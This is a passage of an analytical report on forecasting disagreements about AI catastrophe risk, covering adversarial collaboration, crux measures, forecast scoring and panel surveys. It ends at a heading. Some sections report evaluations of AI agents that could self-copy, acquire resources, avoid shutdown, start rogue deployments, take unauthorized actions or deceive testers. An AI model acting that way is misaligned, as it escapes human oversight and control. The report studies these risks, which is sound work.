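The researchers who ran the project also judged whether the lists matched. They printed many of the answers, so readers can check their work, but a stricter test would not have relied on their judgment. Concerned participants could have read unlabeled summaries of their own position and tried to guess which ones skeptics had written. If they did no better than chance, it would have been hard to argue that the skeptics had learned a caricature.

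The researchers asked participants for their general opinion of the other group, but not whether that group had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned participants, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants commented that the other side misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

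Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarize an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. In their summary, they call the project "moderate evidence" against the idea that the sides disagreed because they hadn't engaged with or understood each other. In their conclusion they call it "strong evidence", but "moderate" seems right.

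The forum discussions are in some ways better evidence than the survey, because people had to respond to objections. Kim opened one thread by stating the concerned view that human-level AI might rapidly speed up further AI research, then disputed it. Kim argued that trucks, for example, made it cheaper to ship the parts for more trucks without causing an explosion in the number of trucks. Kim also argued that if AI companies only needed more brains, they could already hire far more clever people than they do.

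Xander, who was concerned about AI risk, replied that good machine-learning researchers are scarce and slow to train, whereas a company could run huge numbers of AI researchers at a small fraction of the cost. Kim agreed that money was a limit, but said Google had plenty and still chose not to hire more researchers. Kim could be wrong about this and still have understood Xander's argument.

Blake had a similar exchange with one of the moderators, who argued that an AI with almost any purpose would benefit from more resources and might kill people as a side effect of getting them. Blake agreed that this could happen, but he could imagine many other futures, including one in which an AI wanted only a quiet place and a few solar panels so it could do mathematics forever, and he saw no good reason to expect the deadly ones. He also thought a truly intelligent system would have better things to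 do than consume the universe for some narrow purpose. That last argument assumes that greater intelligence brings wiser goals, which people concerned about AI usually deny. Blake was therefore rejecting a premise of their case, which he had just discussed in several long posts.

Other remarks raise more doubt about whether the skeptics understood the arguments, though they don't clearly show ignorance. Gus thought of extinction from AI as a risk from sentience, and Flint asked why anyone should assume that an AI would be relentlessly hostile. The usual case for concern requires neither sentience nor hostility, since an AI that feels nothing about people could still use up what they need to live. But Gus added that by sentience he might just mean independent agency, and Flint elsewhere mentioned the possibility of an AI that destroys nearly everything to reuse its atoms.

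In the forum discussion, one reader, MaxRa, found the skeptics' reasons unconvincing and suspected that they hadn't thought deeply enough about the arguments. Another, titotal, replied that the skeptics had put in 80 hours and that MaxRa simply disagreed with them. Finding someone's conclusion unconvincing is poor evidence that they haven't thought about it, though MaxRa could still be right about some of the skeptics. Ballantyne's warning about diagnosing bias in this way applies equally to diagnosing ignorance.

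The invented numbers from earlier give a rough sense of how strongly the project should count as evidence. After eight weeks of reading, calls and debate, the chance that a merely unfamiliar skeptic would remain skeptical should be lower than the 40% assumed earlier, perhaps 20%. If the figure for considered disagreement stays at 70%, someone who began with even odds would end with odds of 2 to 7 that unfamiliarity explains the skepticism, a probability of about 22%.

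These skeptics had already spent months in the tournament, so the chance that they were unfamiliar with the arguments was probably less than 50%. The project provides no estimate of how many skeptics in general know the arguments. It does provide some evidence about what would happen if they learned them, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether these 11 were typical.

### Whether it matters that the researchers chose skeptics

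David Mathers, a superforecaster who worked on the tournament but not on this project, thought the result should trouble people who are concerned about AI. He wrote in the forum discussion that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade careful people with good predictive records after many hours, it probably isn't strong enough to be an exception. He added that the two sides had different temptations, since AI safety researchers may be some of the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster has little to lose by deciding that the risk is 2% or 3% after all.

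Lawsen objected that the superforecasters had earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several of the concerned participants had records at least as good. He also pointed out that the institute had chosen these superforecasters because they confidently disagreed. Failing to convince them is much weaker evidence against an argument than failing to convince superforecasters picked at random.

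Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts on the skeptical side, agreed that the skeptics' low starting estimates meant nothing, since the researchers had selected for them. But he thought it was still worth knowing that the skeptics didn't then raise their estimates by a few percentage points, as they could have if they had found flaws in their earlier thinking.

Sanders is right, but selection can affect how far people move as well as where they start. Anyone the tournament had already persuaded to go above 1% wasn't eligible to be a skeptic in the new project. Suppose 30 out of 100 superforecasters would respond to a good presentation of the case for catastrophe, and the tournament had already persuaded 20 of them. That leaves 80 people, of whom 10 are persuadable. A random group of 11 from those 80 would include none of the persuadable ones about 21% of the time, compared with less than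 2% for a random 11 from the original 100.

The tournament can't have removed many people this way, because it changed so few minds. This supports Mathers's reply to Lawsen. He granted that the 11 were not a random sample, but said the tournament's superforecasters were much closer to one and hadn't moved toward the experts either. When critics blamed the conditions, the institute improved them and got the same result from a more skeptical group, whose median wasn't very far below that of the other superforecasters. Mathers concluded that the less skeptical superforecasters probably wouldn't have moved either.

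That is a reasonable guess, but it combines results from a fairly representative group that had poor discussions and an unrepresentative group that had good ones. The skeptics closest to 1% were probably the most open to persuasion, and the project can't show how 80 hours would have affected people who started at 2% or 5%.

The same reasoning applies to the skeptics' arguments. The institute chose the concerned participants because it expected high estimates from them, so their failure to come down to 1% isn't much evidence that the case for doubt is weak. Their recruitment could also have biased the group in less obvious ways. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, its staff recommended or approved the domain experts on the concerned side, and they chose much of what the skeptics read. This gave the foundation a lot of influence over how the case for concern was presented, and it had strong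 reason to want the case presented well. If anything, that makes the skeptics' lack of movement more informative.

Concern is also hard to separate from profession in this study, because nearly all the skeptics were generalist forecasters and all the concerned participants were specialists. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question and met deadlines more often, and wondered whether personality played a part. They also found that concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which skeptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

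Sanders suggested that this last difference might come from the positions rather than the people who hold them. Skeptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. The concerned are predicting a break with the past, so they have to explain why it will occur, whatever kind of argument they prefer. Mathers proposed checking whether concerned people also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they do, they are at least consistent, whether or not that trust is justified. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The researchers didn't test this, but they listed it as something they would like to study.

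## What evidence the two sides said would change their minds

By the end of the 2023 collaboration, the skeptics had heard the case for catastrophe at length and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. That doesn't show whether they were closed-minded, since a closed-minded group would have done the same. One way to find out is to ask people in advance what would change their minds, then check whether they do change them when it happens.

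Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of a larger question. Together they came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was, usually by 2030, and how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if that event happened.

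### How to measure a crux

A dramatic event can be a poor crux. Almost any skeptic would reconsider if an AI killed a million people next year, but a skeptic who thinks this is nearly impossible doesn't expect to learn anything by waiting to see whether it happens. The researchers therefore used a measure called value of information, which combines how much an answer to a question would change someone's view with how likely they think that answer is.

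They give the example of a skeptic who starts at 1%, thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening, and would go up to 3.37% if it did. Those numbers also determine what the skeptic should think if it doesn't happen:

(1% − 0.20 × 3.37%) / 0.80 ≈ 0.41%.

The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, is

0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%,

which is where the skeptic started. This is true of any consistent forecaster. If you expect future evidence to raise your forecast on average, you already have a reason to raise it today.

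Since the average change is always zero, the researchers measured how much more accurate a forecaster expects to become. They used a logarithmic score, which penalizes you heavily for saying that something is nearly impossible when it turns out to be true. For someone who moves from probability *p* to probability *q*, the expected gain is

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

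With base-10 logarithms, the skeptic gains about 0.0076 if the crux happens and 0.0010 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives a value of information of about 0.0023. That is nearly a tenth of the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which is about 0.0243 for the skeptic.

For the median skeptic, the most informative question would provide 9.5% as much information as knowing the outcome for certain, compared with 5.3% for the median concerned participant. The skeptics had less uncertainty to resolve, but they did name evidence that would resolve some of it.

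### Why a skeptic can't expect to move much

The skeptics expected only tiny changes in their forecasts in absolute terms. Anyone who starts with a very low probability has to expect this, so it isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness.

Suppose someone whose forecast is 0.1% says there is a 30% chance that it will be 1% or higher by 2030. Even if it would otherwise fall to zero, their average future forecast would be at least 0.3%, three times their current one. To be consistent, they can give this rise at most a 10% chance, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. If their forecast would otherwise fall only to 0.05%, the limit is about 5%.

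Someone at 25% has much more room to move. They could expect a 20% chance of falling to 5%, provided they would rise to 30% otherwise. A concerned participant can therefore predict much larger changes in their own forecast than a skeptic can, without being any more open-minded.

One skeptic noticed this kind of inconsistency in their own forecast. They had put the risk at 0.000001%, then said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their mind, almost certainly upward. They realized their forecast must be too low and raised it tenfold. Later they did so again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". This person was willing to correct a mistake, even if the second change was arbitrary.

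### What each side was waiting for

These are some of the cruxes that mattered most to one side or the other. The figures are group medians, so no row describes a single person. Before considering any crux, the median was about 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned participants.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: skeptics | Chance it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
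|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.75% | 25% |
| An AI, acting on its own, heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
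| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |

For each side, the most valuable question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think, probably rightly, that participants saw such a change as a sign of new evidence and weren't just planning to follow the crowd. Still, seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the answer wouldn't affect them at all. Gus said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why he should change his mind when they changed theirs. But researchers who became less worried would be contradicting their own earlier warnings, and that ought to count for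 something even with someone who distrusts their usual reasoning.

The skeptics mostly said they would change their minds if they saw AI do something dangerous, or saw weapons that could kill everyone. The concerned participants cared more about whether anyone knew how to make AI safe. Both sides put the chance of a theoretical solution to alignment at 5%, but such a solution would lower the concerned participants' median forecast to 2% and leave the skeptics' median unchanged.

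Some commonly debated questions mattered little. Whether the US economy would grow by more than 4% a year until 2030 had no value as evidence for the median member of either group, and impressive progress in mathematics had little more. The skeptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned side's figure. If it did, their median forecast of catastrophe would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12%, so a skeptic who barely reacted to such a breakthrough would be acting consistently with the group's forecasts.

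### The best crux for bringing the sides together

The question most likely to reduce the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous.

The researchers identified it with a second measure, value of discrimination, which compares how much two people disagree now with how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer. They calculated it for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, and one of two versions of the METR question was the best crux for 49 of them. For Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned, it works like this:

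1. Blake puts the risk at 0.20% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, so they are 22.7 points apart.
2. If the answer is yes, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap grows to about 30 points.
3. If the answer is no, Blake goes to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, and the gap shrinks to about 19 points.
4. Blake thinks a yes is 15% likely and Yael thinks it is 31.5% likely. The researchers combine these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%.
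5. Weighted by that compromise, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, or one point less than now.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, and the reduction on that scale is 5.35%. No other question reduced disagreement much more for the typical pair.

A large reduction was never likely, so five percent need not be seen as a failure. If Yael's own 31.5% estimate of the chance of a yes replaces the compromise figure, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael can't expect to change position on average. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. The expected reduction comes almost entirely from allowing that Yael may have overestimated the chance of a yes. The researchers point out that two people would probably disagree less already if one question could be expected to settle most of their argument.

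The median skeptic gave a yes only a 1% chance, but said that a yes would raise their estimated probability of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. An appendix gives a smaller typical change, from 0.1% to 0.25%. Some individuals said they would raise their estimates much further. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, reasoning that a self-copying AI that nobody could detect would need only one mistake or one angry person to set it off. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%.

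A yes would make eight of the concerned participants more worried and three less worried. Ume's estimate would drop from 60% to 3%, because Ume thinks a system able to do all this, and willing to let its testers see it, would probably share human goals. Each answer can be consistent, but together they mean that some concerned people could present either result as support for their fears. So holding anyone to a prediction requires knowing what that person said.

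### Where the METR crux stands in 2026

The deadline is four years away. Under the original wording, the evidence must come from real-world conditions or close simulations of them, and the evaluator decides what counts as "effective". If evaluators disagree, a panel of experts decides what most of them believe.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

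METR's assessment addresses nearly the same question as the crux, but it doesn't amount to a yes. A yes requires a conclusion that models *can* do these things, including successfully avoiding deactivation. METR said only that small deployments were plausible and that the agents couldn't make them hard to remove. It also expected the deployments' robustness to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

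Other evaluators' findings are mixed. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that agents in a British safety evaluation had taken unauthorized actions online (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

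A skeptic can update before the question is officially answered. Suppose someone with the skeptics' median answers now thinks a yes is 30% likely, up from 1%. Their forecast of catastrophe should rise to 0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 0.1%, or 0.37%, more than three times what it was. If it is still 0.1%, they should be able to say why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains every participant's forecasts under an alias, so a researcher could make this calculation for each of them. But those forecasts date from 2023, and only new answers from the same people could show whether they updated as they said they would.

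James, Eve and Blake may have good excuses for not changing their minds. James said in advance that a model might only barely have the three abilities, and that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to announce that a model had technically passed. Blake said his 15% would be far lower if the question required a model to do these things unprompted in the real world. Excuses given beforehand are more credible than ones thought of afterward, but these could cover almost any result short of an AI actually escaping.

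The concerned participants were not very reliable at predicting what would change their minds either. They mostly said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public had started paying attention. They also changed their minds about how their forecasts would move if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise their forecast to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their initial forecast.

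### Near agreement over a thousand years

The two sides had similar long-run expectations for powerful AI, which the researchers defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

They also came close on the chance that AI would eventually do something terrible. The researchers counted human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a collapse in well-being, in which people in the median country would rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (The actual figure in 2020–2022 was about 5.7.) These are the median forecasts:

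| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly. Concerned participants expected the danger to come this century or probably not at all, while skeptics spread the risk over the whole period. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

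The two sides gave similar totals but disagreed widely about what would happen. The concerned participants' median probability that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with 0.02% for the skeptics. The skeptics were more worried about people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state (4% against 2%). They gave a 13.5% chance to a world in 2100 where powerful AI is widely used and people rate their lives above 8 out of 10, compared with 38% for the concerned side.

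### What remained in dispute

Skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but human dominance until 2450, which seems odd. In follow-up calls, they explained that the last few percent of tasks could take a very long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars, and that machines good at thinking might still be bad at physical work. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of cost or a collective decision. Two skeptics said they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory experience as humans do.

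Concerned participants replied that AI could speed up its own development and could act through people or computer systems, without needing robots. They put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 at 43%, while the skeptics put it at 2%, and every skeptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. But such growth wouldn't settle the argument about risk. Of two concerned participants, Vincent would take it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, while Stella would take it as a sign that people had learned to control it.

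**How far to trust a long theoretical argument.** On one call, Blake told Wesley, a concerned participant, that existing safeguards didn't look sufficient and that he didn't know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how this fit with a risk of one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for millions of possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why people would be fine in 99% of them.

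Wesley had a point, because the world's complexity doesn't by itself make survival likely. The skeptics had the further assumption Blake needed, that the world usually changes slowly and people respond to danger. James compared humanity to an immune system that reacts when something harmful appears. The concerned participants started instead from the many large mammals that died out after a more intelligent species arrived. Both sides relied on history as well as theory, but they disagreed about which part of history AI resembles.

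The two sides disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Claire, a skeptic, cited Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people reachable only by air or sea. Ike pointed to the millions of subsistence farmers in Papua New Guinea. An AI would have to reach all of these people before anyone could organize a defense. Pascal, on the concerned side, imagined an AI that first became popular and rich enough to reshape the world, leaving hardly anyone out of reach. Others argued that our failure to think of a method shouldn't reassure us much if the AI is much cleverer than we are. The existence of remote places like Iqaluit is a good argument that some people would survive a plague or nuclear war, but a much weaker argument that anyone would survive a machine-run civilization with centuries to expand.

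### Ignorance, bias or different starting points

Ignorance explains little of the disagreement. The skeptics' cruxes included the abilities that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and nine of the 11 skeptics said that seeing those abilities would make them more worried. Blake admitted on the call that he didn't know current safeguards in enough detail to judge them firmly, so more technical knowledge might have changed his view. But he already suspected that the safeguards weren't good enough, and he still thought catastrophe was very unlikely.

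Bias is harder to rule out, because a biased person can safely promise to change their mind if something they consider almost impossible happens. The skeptics expected plenty of harm from AI, so their forecasts don't look like general optimism. But they put most of that harm after 2100, when nearly everyone alive today will be dead, as someone looking for reassurance might. The concerned participants' forecasts fit the equally unflattering account that Mathers suggested of AI safety researchers.

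Different starting assumptions fit the answers best, because they explain how people can agree that powerful AI is coming and still differ by a factor of 200 on how likely it is to destroy civilization this century. Either side could still be biased, since people can hold starting assumptions for bad reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that training, personality and social incentives may all influence which assumptions people find natural.

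## The tournament's short-term forecasts scored against events

Participants in the 2022 tournament also answered questions about the next few years, which can be checked long before their forecasts of extinction by 2100. If skeptics doubt the danger from AI because they are biased or poorly informed, their short-term forecasts might show it. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters, the more skeptical group, did worse than domain experts on AI questions but about equally well overall. Accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than inaccurate ones.

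### What they expected and what happened

Participants finished forecasting in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four of the outcomes concerned how well AI would do on tests. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to what happened:

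| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three results were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four outcomes were independent, these would multiply to a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so anyone who got that wrong was likely to get all four wrong. Treating them as a single outcome gives a ratio between 2 and 4, which is probably closer to the truth.

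Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

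The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on climate. This looks more like a general expectation that the world changes slowly than a prejudice about AI. The same expectation may explain their low estimates of extinction risk, where it could as easily be wrong as right.

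Expecting little change was a good strategy for most of the 38 questions. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

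### Whether accurate forecasters were more worried

The argument from track record is that people who have predicted well so far deserve more trust about things nobody can check yet. Either side can use it. David Mathers relied on it when he said people worried about AI catastrophe should be troubled that careful forecasters with good records weren't persuaded, and a critic could now reply by citing the Olympiad.

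The institute tested whether participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and calculated each group's median risk estimate. It measured the uncertainty of those medians by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the same participants and seeing how much the medians vary.

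This rules out a strong relationship between accuracy and worry but not a weak one. If there were no relationship, about 95% of samples of 169 people would show a correlation between −0.15 and 0.15. If the analysis included only the 110 or so people who stayed to the end, the range would be about −0.19 to 0.19.

Luck in the accuracy scores makes a real correlation between skill and worry harder to detect. If lasting differences in skill account for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck accounts for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, because it is multiplied by the square root of one quarter. In a group this size, a correlation of 0.15 is barely distinguishable from zero.

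The choice of questions is a bigger problem, because most weren't about AI and many could hardly separate good forecasters from bad ones. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the distance between a forecast and the outcome, so a forecaster who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen beats one who gives 3% by only 0.0008. On the Olympiad question alone, the two groups' scores differ by 0.12, about 150 times as much.

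Short-run questions may also fail to distinguish the most worried participants from the others. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. If their forecasts for 2024 looked much like everyone else's, scoring those forecasts won't show who is right about 2100.

A correlation near zero could also result from two real correlations that cancel out. People who expect slow change would score well on carbon capture and badly on AI, so their overall score would be average. Scoring the AI questions separately would help, but it would leave only a few outcomes, most of which depended on the same surprise.

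A later survey that asked only about AI also found no clear relationship. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly recruited through X and a newsletter called AI Digest, who predicted a year of AI developments. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Those who expected such machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the questions about AI benchmarks, while those who expected them later averaged 0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A gap at least that large between the two averages would appear 39% of the time if the groups were equally good at forecasting.

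That survey compared people by when they expected advanced AI, not by how dangerous they thought it was, and it had few skeptics. Its median forecasts were close on several benchmarks. Respondents expected AI to solve 40% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, and it solved 40.7%. But they were forecasting only one year ahead, some of them after seeing a large jump in the scores, so this doesn't show that they would have beaten the superforecasters in 2022. This mostly unskeptical group also underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

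### Slow to accept progress, or right about danger anyway?

The inaccurate AI forecasts could mean that skeptics are slow to accept AI progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, found something similar in an experiment on benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the prediction company Hypermind underestimated progress by more than any other group. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

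A single miss can be bad luck, since events with a 10% chance do happen, but repeating the mistake after seeing the first results is harder to excuse. Forecasters might do so because they explain away unwelcome news, or because they don't follow the field closely enough to know why the news happened. Peter McCluskey recalls superforecasters dismissing recent AI progress as hype, which fits both explanations.

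The other reading is that misjudging how fast AI will improve doesn't show that anyone has misjudged the danger. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100 and still expected people to survive it. Faster progress should raise their estimates of the risk somewhat, because it leaves less time to prepare and more of the century in which something could go wrong, but not necessarily to the level of the concerned group's.

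Suppose a superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 0.38%, gives a 10% chance to progress as fast as what happened, and thinks such progress would triple the risk. If *x* is the risk with slower progress, then

0.10 × 3*x* + 0.90 × *x* = 0.38%,

so *x* is about 0.32%, and the risk with fast progress is about 0.95%. On learning that progress was fast, this person should move to 0.95%. That is two and a half times their old forecast, but less than a third of the AI experts' 3%. Someone whose estimate depended more heavily on slow progress would have to move further. A skeptic who concedes the error and doesn't move at all owes an explanation, which could be that their doubts never depended on speed.

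This defense works less well for skeptics who think AI won't acquire dangerous abilities soon. OpenAI rates the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from "medium" to "high", which it did that year. Epoch AI also cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help with biological work. A mistake about biological weapons bears more directly on catastrophe than a mistake about the Olympiad, although it concerns what people could do with AI, not whether AI would take control.

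### Superforecasters' views since 2025

If superforecasters were refusing to learn from AI progress, their forecasts should have stayed behind. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in November 2025, makes it possible to check this through monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The survey in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, people working in industry, economists and policy think tank staff, a broader group than the tournament's AI specialists.

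The experts have also continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025, their median forecast was that the best AI would score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, so they did underestimate progress, but percentages make the error look larger than it was.

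By spring 2026, the superforecasters had moved closer to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's effect on society by 2040 with how the same people had rated it nine months earlier. The ten-point scale puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them roughly in half.

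On some questions the superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts. They thought that by 2028 AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts said 2030. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost all of their non-physical work. The superforecasters' median date for it was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. Both groups gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100.

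Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI will improve in the near term. In April and May 2026, they expected that by the end of the year the longest tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would take a person about three and a half hours. METR measured three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

These revisions count against the idea that superforecasters simply won't accept AI progress. They also offer a partial test of whether accepting rapid progress makes people more afraid. Of the superforecasters, 69.8% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts. So superforecasters can expect rapid progress and remain optimistic. But someone can think AI will probably do a lot of good and also give it a 5% chance of killing everyone, so these answers don't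 show how the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe have changed. The institute would need to ask the tournament's superforecasters for those estimates again to find out.

Some LEAP forecasts will be hard to score. One question asked what percentage of panelists would later choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, and the institute first reported the answers as probabilities of each scenario. But someone who expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that most of them will. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel.

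### What the 2030 questions can settle

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, but only five domain experts answered. Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research, the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, and how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work. The group also includes questions on global temperature, solar and wind power, disease outbreaks and nuclear weapons.

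The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. That will be a better test than the 2025 scoring, because the questions leave more time for disagreements about AI to affect the answers. Forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will contribute very little to this test. If one person gave a catastrophe a 0.5% chance and another gave it 0.01%, reaching 2030 without one would favor the second by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.005.

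## AI researchers and forecasters asked to judge the arguments themselves

Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% may never have heard the argument for it, or may accept most of the argument but reject one step. Asking about each step separately helps distinguish these possibilities. In early 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, explained parts of the argument to 97 AI researchers and asked what they thought. Later that year, superforecasters began estimating the probability of each premise in a report on the danger by Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

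A little over half of the researchers accepted each argument they heard. The superforecasters were more convinced than Carlsmith that AI would be hard to align, but much less convinced that misaligned AI would end up in control.

### What Gates told the researchers

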